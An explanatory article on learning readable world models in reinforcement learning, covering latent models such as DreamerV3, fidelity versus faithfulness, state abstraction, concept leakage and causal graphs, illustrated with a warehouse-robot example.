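# Explainable world models in reinforcement learning: how they are learned and how far they can be trusted

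## What a world model is and why people want to read it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Some of these programs also learn a world model, which predicts how their surroundings will change in response to an action. The best-known world models are neural networks, which consist of long rows of unlabeled numbers. A smaller body of research tries to learn world models that people can read, with named variables and rules they can follow. Researchers hope that anyone who can follow the model can also work out what the program will do and why.

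### Agents, rewards and policies

The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every situation. At each step, the agent receives a reward, a number for how good or bad the step was. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A state's value under a policy is the expected sum of rewards from that state onwards when the agent follows that policy.

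The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. An MDP also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which real sensors seldom allow. Many versions add a discount factor a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

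A warehouse robot makes a convenient example. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a package-delivery agent that has trained on the main corridor and then picks out a rarely visited shortcut, which its model wrongly predicts to be safe from forklifts. Delgrange gives no figures, so suppose the following. The robot earns 10 for a delivery, pays 1 for every step, and loses 50 in a collision, which ends the trip. The corridor takes 4 steps and is safe, so its value is 10 − 4 = 6. The shortcut takes 2 steps, but with probability p the robot runs into a forklift on the second of them. It cannot see the forklift before it enters, so at the entrance the matter is one of pure chance. Without discounting, the value of the shortcut is

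(1 − p)(10 − 2) + p(−50 − 2) = 8 − 60p.

The shortcut is the better route only while p stays below 1/30, or about 3.3%. At p = 0.1 it is worth 2.

### Learning with and without a model

The robot does not know p. It could choose a route without estimating p, by averaging the total reward from its past trips on each route and preferring the route with the higher average. This is called model-free learning. If p is 0.1 and the robot makes enough trips, the shortcut's average settles near 2 and the robot keeps to the corridor, though nothing in its memory represents a forklift.

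In model-based learning, the robot first estimates the dynamics and then computes what to do. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly divides the field into learning a dynamics model and combining it with planning. Here the robot would count collisions, estimate p and put the estimate into 8 − 60p. One advantage is that it can recompute the value when the task changes. If better bumpers cut the penalty for a collision from 50 to 5, the shortcut's value becomes 8 − 15p, which is 6.5 at p = 0.1, and the robot can switch routes at once. A model-free robot would have to learn this from new trips. The usual reason for wanting a model is that an agent that can simulate the environment needs less experience in the real one.

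An agent can plan with its world model in two ways. In what Murphy calls decision-time planning, it looks ahead through the model before each action. In background planning, the model generates simulated experience for training the policy, which then chooses actions without using the model. Explaining an agent's choices by its world model requires knowing which kind of planning it uses.

### What a latent world model predicts

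DreamerV3 is a widely used agent of the background kind. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) applied it to more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Its world model is latent, meaning its states are vectors inside a neural network.

At each step, an encoder compresses the current input, such as a camera image, into a vector z. A second vector, h, summarizes the history, and a sequence model updates it from the previous h, the previous z and the last action. A dynamics predictor estimates z from h alone. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the input. To simulate the future, the model uses the predicted z instead of the encoder's, takes in another action, and repeats. This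 produces a rollout, which is a sequence of predicted states. Two more networks, a critic that estimates values and an actor that serves as the policy, learn from these rollouts. In the real environment, the actor picks each action from h and z, with no lookahead.

A reader who inspects h and z learns almost nothing from them. The training objective rewards vectors that allow good predictions, but nothing in it ties a coordinate to a concept such as "forklift" or "distance to the door". The coordinates are also arbitrary, because someone could apply any reversible transformation to them and adjust the surrounding networks to undo it without changing any prediction. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes latent representations in general as lacking any built-in semantic vocabulary, and treats this as a structural feature of the architecture that better engineering of the same design would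 not remove.

DreamerV3's decoder turns predicted vectors back into images, so a person can watch the predicted future as a video. The video is useful, but it shows one outcome for one sequence of actions and does not show which features of the scene the prediction depended on.

The other is that the vectors contain meaningful quantities. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions from internal vectors to a known quantity, to two other world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. For the ball's horizontal position in the game Breakout, the best probes reached an R² of 0.85 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect. For its vertical position, they reached 0.58 and 0.57. The probes did much better for both models in Pong, a visually simpler game. Zhang also shifted IRIS's vectors along the directions that the probes had found, and larger shifts changed the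 predictions more. This is some evidence that IRIS uses those directions, although a larger shift in almost any direction might have a similar effect. So the bare vectors explain nothing by themselves, but it is too strong to say that they contain nothing meaningful. However, Zhang had to take the ball's true position from the game's memory to fit the probes. A probe can find only a quantity that a researcher has already chosen to look for, and it doesn't provide a rule for how the ball moves.

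### The proposal: a model that people can follow

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) argue that explanations of reinforcement learning rarely include the dynamics of the environment, although an action often makes sense only in light of its later effects. Ordinary world models capture the dynamics, but they are densely connected networks and therefore useless as explanations. Yu, Ruan and Xing instead learn a sparse model over named variables, in which each variable depends only on those that influence it. In one example, a vacuum cleaner works in a world of two squares. The state is the cleaner's position and whether each square is clean, and the actions are left, right and suck. A person can trace an action through such variables to the reward it brings.

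Readable models take other forms too. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani et al., 2026) represents a state as truth values for concepts such as "the agent is in this cell". A typical rule is that if the agent moves right and the next cell has no wall, it will be in that cell at the next step. People supply the rules, and the system learns only to recognize the concepts in images. *One Life to Learn* (2025) expresses the dynamics as program code, which people can read and edit.

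With such a model, reasoning about the policy is fairly mechanical. An analyst starts from the state in question, takes the policy's action, uses the model to find the next state, and repeats this until the rewards arrive. The analyst then starts again from the same state with a different action and compares the results. This second run is a counterfactual, which describes what would have happened otherwise. In the warehouse example, the whole model is that the corridor takes 4 steps without collisions and the shortcut takes 2 steps with a collision probability of p. A manager who reads this can see why the robot chose its route and that barring forklifts from the shortcut would change the choice.

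People want to read world models for different purposes. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) identifies debugging an agent and working alongside one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) is aimed at users who cannot retrain the agent but can change its environment, for example by moving a pallet that confuses it. Delgrange wants a model that software can check against a formal specification, such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions".

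Readable models are often considered too inaccurate to train an agent on, but Yu and colleagues also claim that theirs came close to dense models in performance, so the same model can both train the agent and explain it. They expect this to make the explanations truer to the agent than those from a post-hoc model, which researchers fit to an agent that doesn't use it, as Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) did in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. This is plausible, but it combines several meanings of trusting a model, and in practice a model can be trustworthy in one sense and not in another.

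### Fidelity, faithfulness and understanding

Fidelity is how closely the world model matches the true dynamics of the environment. Recent experiments strongly suggest that an agent can play well even if the model it learned from has low fidelity. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of five agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each. In the real game, the policy trained in DreamerV3's model scored −20.9, compared with −5.5 for the original agent. The policy trained in STORM's model scored −21, the lowest possible score, compared with 18.7 for the original agent. In some of the simulated games, the ball vanished. Lu and colleagues trained each original agent only once, so the exact scores are not very reliable, but the new policy scored lower than the original agent in all five cases, and for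 DreamerV3 in 23 of 26 Atari games.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found the same mismatch in much simpler tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. They ran each model forward on a recorded series of actions and compared its predicted vectors with those it inferred from the real observations. DreamerV3 and another agent, TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even though their predictions were wrong within a few steps. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and predictive accuracy had no detectable correlation across the tasks.

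These results also bear on faithfulness, which is how closely an explaining model matches what the agent's decisions depend on. If an agent plays well with a poor world model, some of its competence must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the policy and value networks, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest. Explaining its behavior from the world model alone would then miss part of the cause. The concept comes from research on language processing, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the program's reasoning may be the worst case. They also hold that designers' claims that a model is inherently interpretable must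 be tested. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that an agent can reach the correct conclusion by a different line of reasoning from the correct one, so an explanation can be right about the world and still be unfaithful.

Papers use these terms differently. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model "faithful" when it matches the environment, which is fidelity in the sense above, while *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the agent's policy.

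A person who correctly understands an agent can predict what it will do. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to test understanding in roughly this way, by asking people for the agent's next action, its goal, or the change that would make it act differently. Asking people whether they feel they understand measures only their opinion. Singh and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 70 people, who watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee and had to pick out what had gone wrong. People who also saw generated images of what the robot had expected gave correct answers 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those without the images. That is a large gain, though the researchers had deliberately built brittle agents whose failures had a single cause.

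The same participants reported more trust in the robot, even though it had failed in every scenario they watched. Feelings of trust are a poor guide here. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on a system when it gave an explanation, whatever the explanation contained.

A model can have any one of the three properties without the other two. An engineer's traffic simulation may reproduce the forklifts' movements exactly, but the robot does not use it and the manager cannot understand its output. The robot's own latent model may determine every turn it takes, but the model wrongly puts the risk of collision at zero and nobody can read it. A rule of thumb such as "it takes the route with fewer steps" may let the manager predict every turn correctly, but it leaves out the forklifts and plays no part in the robot's decisions.

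### An explanation that is readable, coherent and false

Suppose that p is actually 0.1, and that the robot has taken the shortcut ten times without meeting a forklift. The probability of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so roughly one robot in three would have the same record. A model that estimates p as the share of trips that ended in a collision now gives p = 0 and a value of 8 for the shortcut, so the robot takes it. A manager who wants to know why can read a clear explanation from the model, which is that both routes are free of collisions, the shortcut saves two steps, and 8 is more than 6.

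The manager can follow each line and check the sums. If the robot plans with the model, the explanation is also faithful, because the comparison of 8 with 6 is why it turned. But the shortcut is actually worth 2, so each trip through it loses an average of 4 points compared with the corridor. The error comes entirely from the estimate that the collision probability is zero, which is based on only ten trips. The manager can't spot it by reading the model, because a probability of zero is as easy to read as one of 0.1. Delgrange's remedy is a verifier that marks such a route as uncertified. Without a similar check, the robot will keep using the shortcut until it hits a forklift, after ten more trips on average.

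## Turning observations into variables that people understand

The robot that took the shortcut ten times without a collision had a suitable model with one wrong number, which more trips would have corrected. But if a model lacks a variable that matters, more data only makes its wrong answer more precise. So every method for learning a readable world model begins by choosing the variables, which determine the situations the model can distinguish.

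### When merging states loses nothing

A robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so a model that treated every image as a separate state would never see any state often enough to learn about it. The model needs an abstraction, which is a mapping φ from detailed states to fewer, coarser ones. Li, Walsh and Littman worked out in 2006 when this is harmless. As *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) restates their condition, φ may merge two states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every merged class x,

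R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(x | s₁, a) = P(x | s₂, a).

Here P(x | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s to any state in x after action a. A robot with a red parcel and a robot with a blue parcel never reach identical states, but if φ ignores color, their next states fall into the same classes. Applying the condition at each step shows that the merged model predicts the correct rewards and classes for any sequence of actions. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the condition is equivalent to φ being a structure-preserving map, which means that the result is the same whether the state is simplified before or after the prediction.

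Suppose that the warehouse forklift runs only in the afternoon, so the probability of a collision in the shortcut is 0 in the morning and 0.2 in the afternoon, and that half of the robot's trips fall in each period. A model can safely drop the parcel's color but not the time of day, because taking the shortcut leads to the class "collided" with a different probability in each period. By the earlier formula, 8 − 60p, the shortcut is worth 8 in the morning and −4 in the afternoon, while the corridor is always worth 6. The robot should therefore take the shortcut in the morning and the corridor in the afternoon, which earns an average of 7. A model without the time of day puts the collision probability at 0.1 and the shortcut's value at 2, so the robot always takes the corridor and earns 6. Its explanation, that the shortcut carries a 10% risk of collision, is wrong in both periods.

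Even the figure of 0.1 depends on the robot's schedule. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines a merged model as a weighted average over the detailed states, and many weightings are possible. If only one trip in ten falls in the afternoon, the average probability is 0.02 and the shortcut appears to be worth 6.8. The robot then takes it all day, including in the afternoon, when it is worth −4.

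A bad merge can also break the Markov assumption. In an example from Vereecken and colleagues, the result of an action in a merged state depends on the agent's previous action. Similarly, a recent collision in the warehouse suggests that it is afternoon, so the robot's history contains information that its merged state lacks. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* that samples collected from merged states may depend on one another. For example, ten safe trips on one morning are no evidence about the afternoon. Most accuracy guarantees for model-based learning don't allow for such dependence, but Starre and colleagues recovered guarantees for merges that nearly satisfy the condition by using a statistical inequality that tolerates it.

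An agent that only has to act well can merge more states than one that must also predict the results of its actions. Walsh, Li and Littman list five kinds of abstraction in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, from one that preserves the whole one-step model to one that preserves only the best action. Their small grid world has four variables: two coordinates, a color and a counter. Preserving the optimal value of every action requires the color and both coordinates. Preserving the best action and its value requires both coordinates, and preserving only the best action requires one. Planning with this last abstraction can produce a bad policy, but planning with the other four is safe.

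A merge can make an explanation wrong even if it changes no decision. If the afternoon risk were 0.02, the shortcut would be the better route all day. The model could then drop the time of day without affecting the robot's choices, but the risk it reported to the manager would be wrong.

Satisfying the condition does not make a model's variables readable. A model that merges no states satisfies it, and a latent model can too.

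### Objects and their attributes

The simplest way to get such variables is for a person to write them down, as Yu and colleagues did for their two-square vacuum world. This works if the designer knows which variables matter and the software can measure them. If the designer leaves out the forklift's schedule, for example, the result is the model with the 10% risk.

Another option is to describe a scene by the objects in it. GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025), in *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, studied how much such a description helps an agent. They gave the agent a mapping from raw observations to a set of items, each with an identity and an attribute, such as "potion" and "in inventory". They also gave it low-level policies called behaviors. Each behavior tries to give one item one new attribute, so there are N × m behaviors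 for N items and m attributes. The mapping and the behaviors define an abstracted item-attribute MDP (Ab-MDP), whose states are sets of items and whose actions are behaviors. Each step in the Ab-MDP ends when an item changes, or after a fixed number of low-level steps if none does.

The agent must still learn which behaviors work in which states, and their method for this is MEAD (Model-based Exploration of abstracted Attribute Dynamics). A typical world model assigns a probability to every possible next state, but MEAD's neural network predicts only the probability q that a behavior will succeed. Success changes a single attribute of the current state, and failure leaves the state unchanged. The agent explores without any task reward, planning how to reach combinations of state and behavior that it has rarely tried. When someone later gives it a goal, it treats the states as points on a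 map and assigns each behavior the length −log q. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route to the goal is the plan most likely to succeed.

The network is as opaque as any other, but its inputs and outputs have names, so a person can draw its predictions as a graph. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, the network assigns probabilities of at least 0.98 to the changes that succeed and at most 0.01 to those that fail.

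They tested MEAD on a crafting game with recipes of two to four steps, and on five games in MiniHack, a dungeon environment where agents rarely find a reward by chance. To reach the same final performance, PPO, a standard model-free method, needed about 10 million frames, DreamerV3 needed hundreds of thousands, and MEAD needed roughly a tenth as many as DreamerV3. All three used the Ab-MDP. Of four exploration methods that played MiniHack without it, three did poorly even after 50 million steps, and the fourth was less efficient than PPO with the Ab-MDP. Much of the gain therefore comes from the variables and behaviors that the researchers supplied.

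After 200,000 frames of free play among all the objects, MEAD also did well in the individual games right away, whereas the same pretraining made DreamerV3 learn more slowly than starting from scratch. In a harder game, the agent had to collect a freezing item and a levitating item, levitate, and then cast the freezing spell. MEAD learned this from scratch, while every other method stayed at zero reward.

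GX-Chen and colleagues then tried learning the behaviors and object mapping that they had assumed. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced usable behaviors. They trained a network on 100,000 transitions to learn the object mapping, and the agent planned about as well with it as with the original mapping, despite some recognition errors. The training labels came from their hand-written mapping, though, so people still chose the names. They suggest that image-segmentation and vision-language models could supply objects in future, and leave discovery without labels as an open problem. Attributes in the Ab-MDP are also discrete, so it cannot represent a position or speed exactly.

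The item set leaves out the agent's exact position. Under Li, Walsh and Littman's condition, this is harmless only if a behavior has the same chance of success from every position that the model merges. Whether the model can drop a variable therefore depends on the agent's skills.

### Symbols derived from skills

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) uses this dependence to work out which variables planning requires, given an agent's skills. A skill consists of a policy, a set of states in which it can start, and a rule for when it stops. In the paper's example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock, and it has skills for approaching each object, picking up the key and using it. Four yes-or-no variables are enough for planning: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The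 same four variables are enough both in a tiny grid and for a real robot with cameras and joints, because the skills deal with the extra detail.

They argue from what an agent must check to know that a plan is feasible. Suppose the agent is somewhere in a set of states Z and intends to use skill 1 and then skill 2. It can be certain of starting skill 1 only if Z lies entirely inside I₁, the set of states where skill 1 can start. Let Z₁ be the set of states where skill 1 might end. The agent can be certain of starting skill 2 only if Z₁ lies entirely inside I₂. The plan is feasible exactly when both conditions hold, so any correct test must be equivalent to this one. The agent therefore needs symbols for the sets where skills can start (the preconditions) and the sets where they can end (the effects), and these are enough for a plan of any length.

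A skill's effects can be very complicated if they depend arbitrarily on where the skill began, but they are simple if it ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. If all the skills are of this simple kind, the whole model is a graph, with an arrow from one skill to another whenever every state in which the first can end is one in which the second can start. Some other skills can be split into simple ones. For example, "walk through the door you are facing" has many possible outcomes, but it can be replaced with a separate skill for each door.

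Suppose the warehouse robot may start the skill "cross the shortcut" only in states where the skill is certain to succeed. These states include morning ones but no afternoon ones, and the robot needs a symbol for this set of states in order to plan. If the robot has a clock, the time of day therefore becomes part of the model even though nobody listed it as a variable.

Konidaris and colleagues built a representation of this kind for a simulated playroom with 33 state variables, and an off-the-shelf planner used it to solve the task in a few milliseconds. A physical robot learned its own symbols from 3D scans, map locations and joint angles. One symbol represented whether a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to know before reaching for a bottle inside. A second version of the theory handles uncertain outcomes by replacing sets of states with probability distributions.

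The theory guarantees that the symbols are adequate for planning, but people may still not understand them. Each symbol is a classifier over sensor data, so someone has to look at which sensor readings it picks out before calling it "door open". The symbols also depend on the agent's skills, and some may have no ordinary name.

### Concepts named in advance

Designers can instead name the concepts first and train a network to recognize them. Labeling every image takes a lot of work, but Andreoni and colleagues show that a few labels can be enough when the rules of the environment are fully known. Each of their training runs had yes-or-no labels, such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal, but individual images had none. The network had to find an interpretation of the images that fit both the labels and the rules, which ruled out, for example, one in which the agent jumps across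 the grid. The network recognized the concepts almost perfectly with as few as 50 training runs.

In one test, the researchers changed the game so that a door kept opening and closing. They edited the rules but kept the network, and their model solved 94.9% of the levels, compared with 7.2% for a purely neural model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they had no way to give the neural model the new rule.

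Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, require much less knowledge. They keep DreamerV3's vectors h and z, and add a network that converts them into probabilities for symbols s that the user has named, such as the agent's coordinates. The model must predict the reward r from these symbols alone:

P(r | h, z) = Σₛ P(r | s) P(s | h, z).

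The user supplies P(r | s), the probability of reward r in state s. If the reward is 1 at the goal square (x*, y*) and 0 elsewhere, and the network predicts the two coordinates independently, the predicted chance of a reward is P(x = x*) × P(y = y*). The user can set a new task by changing the goal, and the agent can then plan for it, or train a new policy inside the world model, without further experience.

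Tamassia and colleagues tested this in two flat mazes, two 3D mazes and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained versions with labels for every visited state, with labels only for states that might matter as goals, and with no labels. When planning for new goals, the fully labeled models succeeded in 75.6% of episodes and the partly labeled ones in 69.6%. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in only 79.3%, so most of the failures probably came from the search rather than the model. Training a new policy worked better, and the fully labeled models adapted to all five new tasks almost immediately. DreamerV3 adapted only in the smallest maze, and only when the researchers retrained its whole world model on old experience with new rewards. These results come from three training runs per task.

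Only the reward part of this model is readable. A person can see that the model predicts a reward because it predicts that the agent will be at the goal, but the dynamics that take the agent there are still latent.

### Why prediction does not fix what a variable means

Without labels, the symbols may not mean what their names suggest. In the mazes, the training reward was 1 at the center of one room and 0 everywhere else. A network that recognizes the goal square but scrambles all the others predicts this reward perfectly. The smallest maze has four rooms of nine squares, so even ignoring the doorways, the other 35 squares can be permuted in about 10⁴⁰ ways, all of which fit the training rewards equally well. If the goal moves to another square, 34 out of 35 permutations put the reward in the wrong place. The unlabeled models therefore needed old experience paired with new rewards to adapt,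 and then succeeded on four of the five tasks.

A variable is identifiable if the data determine what it stands for. Predicting the full dynamics as well as the reward doesn't guarantee this, because a reversible transformation of the variables leaves every prediction unchanged, as with DreamerV3's vectors. Imagine two carts on separate rails at positions u and v, which move according to the commands a and b:

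u′ = u + a, v′ = v + b.

A network might instead learn the sum m = u + v and the difference d = u − v, for which

m′ = m + a + b, d′ = d + a − b.

A person would normally think in terms of u and v, but both pairs of variables separate the same states, so the condition for lossless merging gives no reason to prefer either pair.

Rules can leave the same freedom. One rule used by Andreoni and colleagues is that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, the cell to its right is a wall. A network can satisfy this rule by recognizing walls, or by never detecting an agent, since the rule then never applies. Andreoni and colleagues prevented the second outcome by letting the rule adjust only the wall concept. Without this restriction, recognition was poor. They also warn that less complete rules may allow more shortcuts.

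When nobody supplies labels or rules, preferring models with fewer dependencies can narrow the choice of variables. The first cart model has four dependencies, because each position depends on itself and on one command, while the second has six. *CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021) uses this idea to learn variables from pixels. One part of the system maps images to features, and another predicts the next features from the current ones. Training penalizes the number of edges in the causal graph between features while holding prediction quality to a target. The system learns the variables together with the graph, whereas causal discovery usually takes the variables as given. Volodin reports that it can find the graph with the fewest edges in benchmark environments.

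The graph with the fewest edges may not use the variables that people use. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) measured how each variable's next value responds to small changes in the current ones, using the true dynamics of eight simulated robot tasks. In four of the tasks, every possible dependency appeared at some point, while in the other four, between 5% and 19% never did. Many dependencies disappeared temporarily, for instance when a robotic finger was not touching the object it was supposed to turn. A penalty that allows edges to appear and disappear may therefore suit such tasks better than one that favors a single sparse graph.

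A penalty can also remove real edges. The sparse model in *Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) missed seven true dependencies, probably because their effects were small. All seven concerned how the strength of a force varies with distance. In the warehouse, the forklift's schedule affects the outcome of about one trip in ten, so a strong enough penalty could remove its edge.

### Extra information inside a named concept

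Even a correctly named concept can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. It arises because a network usually represents a concept as a number between 0 and 1, and later parts of the model can use the exact number.

Suppose the warehouse model has the concept "at the shortcut entrance" but no variable for the time of day. The designers train the network to match the concept's labels and to predict collisions. The light changes during the day, so the network can learn to output 0.99 at the entrance in the morning and 0.95 in the afternoon. Both count as "yes", so the concept matches its labels perfectly. The next part of the model learns to predict a collision probability of 0 from 0.99 and 0.2 from 0.95. The predictions are correct, but a manager sees the same named state with a value of 8 in the morning and −4 in the afternoon, and can't explain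 the difference from the named variables.

Ordinary training favors this arrangement. With logarithmic loss, a common measure of error, outputs of 0.99 and 0.95 instead of 1 add about 0.03 per trip to the error on the labels, but distinguishing morning from afternoon cuts the error on collisions by about 0.07. If both errors count equally, encoding the time of day in the decimals lowers the total error.

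Designers can check for leakage by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the model makes its prediction. In this example, both predictions would return to 0.1, which would show them that a variable is missing. A drop in accuracy after rounding doesn't prove leakage, since the decimals may reflect real doubt about whether the concept applies.

Another precaution is to put nothing after the concepts that could learn such a code. The model of Andreoni and colleagues applies fixed rules to its concepts, and Tamassia and colleagues compute the reward with a fixed function. However, the policy that Tamassia and colleagues train inside their model still acts on h and z, which can contain information that the symbols omit, such as the direction the agent is facing. The symbols can therefore explain the predicted reward without explaining the agent's choice of action.

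## Learning a graph of causes and effects

People can't follow a model that predicts each variable from all the others, even when every variable has a name. A causal graph simplifies the model because it has an arrow from one variable to another only if the first directly influences the second. Experts can draw this graph by hand, or a program can learn it from the agent's experience.

### Structural causal models

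A structural causal model (SCM) is a causal graph with an equation for each endogenous variable, which is a variable whose value is determined within the model. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model. The equation for an endogenous variable vⱼ uses only the variables that directly determine it. These are its parents, PA(vⱼ), and the graph has an arrow from each of them to vⱼ. If the relationship is random, the equation gives a probability distribution, Pr(vⱼ | PA(vⱼ)), instead of a single value.

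The two-square vacuum world of Yu and colleagues has four exogenous variables: the cleaner's position, whether each square is clean (clean₁ and clean₂), and the action a. The endogenous variables are the next position, the next condition of each square, and "failure", which is true if the cleaner runs into the boundary. With a prime for next values, the rules of this world are:

position′ = 1 if a = Left, 2 if a = Right, and position if a = Suck

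clean₁′ = true if clean₁ is true, or if a = Suck and position = 1

clean₂′ = true if clean₂ is true, or if a = Suck and position = 2

failure = true if a = Left and position = 1, or if a = Right and position = 2

Four inputs and four outputs allow 16 arrows, but these equations need only 10. For example, there is no arrow from clean₂ to clean₁′, because dirt in one square doesn't affect the other.

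The equations are causal because they still hold when someone changes a variable from outside (an intervention). Suppose the cleaner always cleans square 1 before it moves to square 2. Seeing it in square 2 is then good evidence that square 1 is clean, but carrying it there by hand does not clean square 1. The equation for clean₁′ predicts this correctly, whereas a model based on correlations may not.

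### A graph drawn by experts

The action influence model of Madumal and colleagues extends an SCM by attaching an action to each arrow. A variable has a separate equation for each action that influences it. In the vacuum world, clean₁′ depends on clean₁ and the position if the action is Suck, but only on clean₁ if the action is Left. Someone who asks about one action can ignore the arrows for the others. Yu and colleagues count one equation for every pair of an action and an endogenous variable, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 equations here.

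Madumal and colleagues applied this to a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine state variables and four actions. In their graph, the numbers of supply depots and barracks influence the size of the army only when the agent trains new units. People drew the arrows, and a program learned the equations by regression while the agent trained. It stored the agent's steps, sampled them at random, and used each sampled step to update only the equations for the action taken in that step.

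The equations were tested on how well they predicted the agent's next action. The predicted action was the one attached to the equation whose output differed most from its variable's current value. With linear regression, the predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft. With the best of three regression methods, they were correct about 70% to 86% of the time in four simpler tasks, but only 57% in a walking task, whose continuous actions the formalism doesn't handle.

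Madumal and colleagues argue that people can specify the direction of causes fairly easily, and that what they specify can be tested against data. But the researchers also list the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness. Training cannot add an arrow that the experts leave out of the graph.

### Finding the arrows from data

Yu and colleagues learn the graph's arrows, though people still choose the variables. They divide both the state and the action into variables, with the state's written s₁, s₂ and so on. They also allow outcomes, such as "failure", which are results of a step that aren't part of the next state. The user defines the reward as a sum of terms calculated from these variables, so the program doesn't have to discover what the reward depends on. The inputs u are the current state and action, and the outputs v are the next state and outcomes.

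The direct way to learn an action influence model is to split the data by action and find a graph for each part. This leaves less data for each graph and is impossible with continuous actions. Yu and colleagues therefore learn one graph for all actions and specialize it afterwards. They draw an arrow from input uᵢ to output vⱼ exactly when

vⱼ is not independent of uᵢ, given all the other inputs.

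The test is whether uᵢ still helps to predict vⱼ once every other input is known. Suppose the cleaner tends to move right when square 2 is dirty. The condition of square 2 is then correlated with the cleaner's next position. But among steps with the same position, action and condition of square 1, the condition of square 2 makes no difference to the next position, so there is no arrow between them. If square 1 is dirty and the action is Suck, however, whether square 1 becomes clean depends on where the cleaner is, so the position gets an arrow to clean₁′.

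With limited data, the program has to use a statistical test to make this decision. The test gives a p-value, which is small when the observed dependence would be surprising if the two variables were independent. The program draws an arrow if the p-value is below a threshold η.

Yu and colleagues prove that their rule finds the correct parents under certain assumptions, and that the parents don't depend on which policy collected the data. One assumption is faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data only when the structure of the graph makes them so. A policy with no randomness can violate it. If the cleaner always takes the same action in a given state, then fixing the state also fixes the action, and the test can't detect the action's effect. For their main example of explaining an existing policy, Yu and colleagues added noise to the policy's actions while collecting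 data.

### Which causes matter for which action

The graph gives the parents of each output but not the equation that connects them. Yu and colleagues fit each equation with a neural network that takes only the parents as inputs. It converts each parent state variable into a vector and computes a query vector q from the action. Each state variable also has a key vector kᵢ, which is fixed once training ends. The influence weight of state variable i is

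αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ · q)),

where the sum runs over all the parent state variables. The action gets the remaining weight. The network adds up the vectors in proportion to these weights, and a decoder turns the total into a probability distribution for the output. This is a form of attention, a standard way for a network to weight its inputs.

Since the keys are fixed and q depends only on the action, the weights are the same in every state where the agent takes that action. Yu and colleagues can therefore produce a graph for each action by keeping only the parents whose weight exceeds a second threshold, τ. Suppose that under Suck, the exponentials for clean₁ and the position are 4 and 5 when predicting clean₁′. Their weights are then 0.4 and 0.5, with 0.1 left for the action. If the exponentials are 8.8 and 0.2 under Left, the weights are 0.88 and 0.02. With τ = 0.1, the position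 is correctly kept as a parent of clean₁′ under Suck but not under Left.

An influence weight is only a rough measure of influence, because a variable with a small weight can still have a large effect if its vector is large. The weights also can't change with the state, so they can't represent influences that are present only in some states, like those that Pandaram and colleagues found in simulated robots.

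To explain an action, Yu and colleagues trace a causal chain from it to the reward. They start from the action and the state it was taken in, and use the model and the policy to simulate the most likely next few steps. If the real steps were recorded, they can use those instead. They then copy the variables for each step and connect them with the arrows for that step's action. In the first step, they leave out arrows into variables that the action cannot affect. Finally, they search for every path that leads to a reward of interest.

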